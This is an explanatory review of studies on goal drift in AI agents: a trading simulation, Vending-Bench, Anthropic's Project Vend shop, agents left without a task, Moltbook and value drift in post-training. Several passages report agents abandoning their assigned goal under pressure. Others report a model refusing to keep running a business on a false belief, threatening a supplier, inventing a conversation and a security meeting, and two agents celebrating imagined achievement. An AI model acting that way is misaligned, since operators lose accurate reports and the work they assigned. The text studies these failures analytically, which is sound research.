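Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage an investment fund. They prompted each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. They then used news articles and emails from stakeholders to pressure the model towards the other goal, but never instructed it to switch. Each run lasted 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year, and the researchers repeated every setting 20 times with different sets of messages. The model's earlier actions stayed in its context, which grew to more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the longest experiments.

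The researchers compared how much of its budget a model invested in line with its goal with and without the pressure:

drift = share invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

A model that goes from 80% to 60% has a drift score of 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profits. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most when told to maximise profits. Telling the models to pursue only the stated goal and completely ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

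Some of this drift may have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. An employee who receives repeated complaints from stakeholders might also conclude that the fund's priorities have changed. The messages worked best when they appealed to the model to be helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that post-training rewards, so the pressure may have brought out a disposition the models already had.

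In a harder test, the models had to pursue the opposite goal for up to 64 steps and then recognise when to return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of buying the wrong stocks is about 1.3% of runs, but all 240 runs were variations on one task.

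Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. They first replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift mostly stayed low, so length alone does not explain it. Next, they kept the messages to the model but replaced its earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour. The evidence is weak, because a model that copies nonsense cannot buy stocks and so gets the maximum drift score without having acquired a new goal. Most of the correlations with the original drift were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

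This explanation is close to the third reading, except that the model takes the pattern from its own run rather than from its training text.

#### Taking over from a model that drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used ten runs per setting and a more explicit prompt. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure.

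The researchers then had each model continue a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift over the next ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Because every model continued the same run, the result shows that earlier drift can mislead some models, but not how often it would.

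In another experiment, models pursued profits for 15 steps before researchers rewrote their original prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. They may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier steps rather than holding on to a goal, since nothing in the conversation announced the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned before acting, which would be surprising if it had adopted profit as its own goal.

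Some drift occurred because models only partly carried out the switch to a new goal. After a long period of pursuing lower emissions, many models identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. A model that had adopted lower emissions as its goal would have bought more of those stocks. GPT-5-mini had similar trouble under a vaguer prompt, but followed the goal consistently once the prompt said that the budget included existing holdings.

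### Businesses that start well and fail

Unlike the trading simulation, which repeats one decision, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could keep a simple business going. Each model ran a simulated vending machine, starting with 500 dollars and paying a daily fee of two dollars. It emailed suppliers, set prices and had a second AI agent restock the machine. The researchers, from the company Andon Labs, ran each model five times. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually took five to ten hours of real time. The model could see only the last 30,000 tokens at any moment, but it could save notes and search them later.

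The table shows results for some of the models and for one person, who did the task for five hours. Net worth includes unsold stock.

| Participant | Average net worth | Worst run | Average share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 73% |
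| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Failures often began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed the goods had already arrived. When the second agent couldn't find them, the model treated this as a crisis instead of checking again later.

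In one run, Sonnet declared after about 18 simulated days that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee was still charged to its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It refused to continue on the grounds that "the business is dead". Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not sending goods that had arrived, and threatened legal action with notice periods that shrank from 30 days to one second.

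The initial mistake fits the second reading, since the model misunderstood the state of its own business. Its later behaviour looks more like playing a role. Training text contains many angry letters from customers and businesses, and each letter the model wrote made another, angrier one a more natural continuation. A changed goal is the least convincing explanation. Refusing to keep running the business would have been sensible if it had closed, so Sonnet's false belief can explain the refusal without a new goal.

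In one run, playing a role even helped Gemini 2.0 Flash recover. After giving up, the model began to narrate its situation as a story about a despairing agent. In the story, the agent reread an email and noticed that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock. The model then restocked the machine and made some sales.

#### Was a full memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson doubt that the collapses came from running out of memory. Across nine models, the average day sales stopped correlated at only .17 with the day the 30,000-token memory filled up. But the correlation is this low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took 111 days to fill its memory, while no other model took more than 57. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of .81.

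The higher correlation isn't evidence that full memories cause collapses either. Both measures count simulated days, so a model that lets the days pass with little activity will tend to score high on both. The timing of the collapses is more informative. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled. GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it more memory, though they did only five runs per setting.

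These scores come from models that are now several generations old, and the test has since become longer. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a whole year, and a further version has several models compete, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind. *AutoVend* also points out that readers can learn little from final results about why an agent succeeds or fails.

### A real shop over several weeks

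In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. This was a single continuous run, and the first phase lasted about a month, according to VentureBeat. The full history didn't fit in the model's context, so it kept notes on things like the shop's finances. Employees ordered goods and bargained with Claude over Slack.

The shop lost money. The model offered so many discounts that an employee questioned the policy, since nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. The model agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It didn't reliably learn from the exchange, possibly because a note was lost or unread, or because post-training rewards helpfulness.

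On 31 March, the model invented a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons, a cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, security explained that somebody had modified the model to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After passing on this explanation, it stopped claiming to be a person.

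Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The prompt may have contributed, because it included the words "You are the owner of a vending machine", as Willison reports in *Project Vend*. In training text, the owners of vending machines are people, who sign contracts and make deliveries. The fictional address also strongly suggests that the model was drawing on stories. But the prompt was the same on days the model didn't claim to be human, so the role alone can't explain why the episode began when it did. The invented conversation may have triggered it, since an apparent history of dealing with Sarah fits a person better than a program.

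The model's goal doesn't seem to have changed, since it kept trying to restock the shop and deliver to customers throughout the episode. Its description of itself changed, then reverted within about a day without further training.

#### Did the shopkeeper improve?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a much more successful business. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. The improvement can't be attributed to one model's development over time, because Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the prompts, and added better tools for tracking customers and costs. It also required the model to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of pressing for discounts.

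Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another AI agent based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got a lot of money back. The two agents sometimes chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated nearly 13 hours of supposed achievement, although the business had made $527.

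No person was there to interrupt the two agents, and each enthusiastic message prompted a more enthusiastic reply. Anthropic compares the conversations to a tendency it had already documented in Claude 4 models, so the shopkeeper had not developed a new interest at work. More forceful prompting eventually curbed the conversations. A model that had come to value transcendence over profit might have tried to return to the subject, but the report mentions no such attempt.

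### What models do without a task

A model's behaviour when it has no assigned goal might reveal what it would pursue by itself. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task and ran each of them three times. Each run had ten cycles, and the model ended each cycle by writing a note to itself for the next. It also had a store of saved memories and could write to a human operator, who replied briefly. The runs were fairly short, averaging 45,000 to 83,000 characters of responses depending on the model.

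Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophical.

The models had no task, but their prompt described each one as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles, with instructions to choose what to explore. Writing about one's own existence is a natural response to such a prompt. The operator also influenced the runs. In one, the operator told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the purpose was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free, and the model then chose emergence as its first topic.

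The differences between models are more convincing than the topics, because every model received the same prompt. These differences probably reflect training, and Szeider attributes the patterns to training text rather than self-awareness. But each model was run only three times, and most ran at temperatures of 0 to 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike.

Szeider also asked the models to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human), both after their own runs and after continuing the other models' runs. Grok 4 rated itself at 1.0 on average after its own runs, but at 9.3 after those of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's rating rose much less, from 1.0 to 3.7. Grok's high rating can't have come from anything it had gone through in those runs, because another model had produced them. Grok was continuing a text in which an "I" described a rich inner life, and its answer fit that text.

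No model asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after the session. But there were only 18 runs, so up to about 15% of similar runs could still include such behaviour. The models could also do little except write, save notes and message the operator, so the study is weak evidence about what they would do with more power.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there had apparently founded a religion based on crustaceans, debated their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. If they had done this without human direction, it would be striking evidence of social development.

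Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for about a month. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them on outsiders. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 185,000 active agents and finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. These similarities are evidence of what happened on the site, but they don't identify the cause. We would expect models trained on human forums to write like forum users, and a site modelled on Reddit will channel their posts much as Reddit does.

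Researchers also disagree about how much people were involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. But people chose the agents' instructions and could prompt them to post at any time, and a security flaw allowed anyone to post as any agent. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were linked to the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

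Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human prompting. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured irregularity for each agent as

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

The site had 55,932 agents over 14 days, and 9,838 of them posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by people (above 1), with the rest in between. None of six widely shared phenomena, such as the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions built into the site, and one had an unclear origin.

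The timing of a post is an imperfect guide to who was responsible for it. A person can write an agent's opinions into its instructions and let it post them on a regular schedule, or prompt it at odd hours without telling it what to write. Outages can also distort the timing, and Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study. If an agent posts exactly every four hours but one of its 20 gaps between posts lasts 48 hours, it would score about 1.5 and look human-influenced unless the researcher removes that gap.

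Li treats that shutdown as a natural experiment. Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This confirms that irregular agents tended to have attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. Even so, the study undermines the most dramatic claims about Moltbook, because anyone who claims the agents invented the religion themselves needs evidence that no person suggested it.

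The agents also had little back-and-forth. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents returned each other's attention 23 times less often than people do on social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) discusses whether such activity is social or an "as-if performance", and leaves open the possibility that agents have social behaviour unlike ours.

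#### Five months later

In the longest of these studies, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues found that individual agents' output became less varied over time and that agents became slightly more alike. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months and analysed 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart an agent's own texts were each week and how far they were from the most similar texts by other agents.

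Feng and colleagues would also expect agents to grow more alike if they were adopting norms. But models in closed experiments have also converged when they read one another's output, without further training. Researchers could distinguish conformity from imitation by placing identical agents in communities that reward different behaviour, then swapping the posts they see while leaving each community's rewards unchanged.

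Some agents stayed original, and Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why. The owners of more varied agents tended to value novelty, supply diverse material and revise it when the agent became repetitive. How often they intervened did not distinguish them from other owners. The researchers selected agents by measured novelty and relied on owners' accounts, so they can't show that the owners caused the difference. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the agents had developed interests by themselves.

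### When training sets a model's values

Changes made in training carry over into new conversations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training. They saved copies every 100 or 500 training steps and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They asked every question in an empty context and collected five answers to it. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

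Post-training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' expressed values, often very early. When they trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

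The models mostly copied the stances in their training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was designed to teach values.

Bhatia and colleagues call the changes in the second stage minimal, which slightly understates them. With one method, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. But they argue convincingly that the changes were generally small because the better and worse answers in the standard datasets usually differ in style and seldom in values. When they created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one method changed the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Another, which penalises departures from the starting model, still changed almost nothing. A 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues,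 which Bhatia and colleagues cite, reports that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

Losing track of a long context can't explain these changes, because there was no long context. It is harder to tell whether the models' goals changed or the models were playing a role. The answers in WildChat came largely from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the trained models may have learned to speak like that assistant without coming to value neutrality. To find out, researchers would have to test how the saved copies act, as with the models trained on documents about AI. For instance, they could have the copies manage the fund in the trading simulation with no goal in the prompt.
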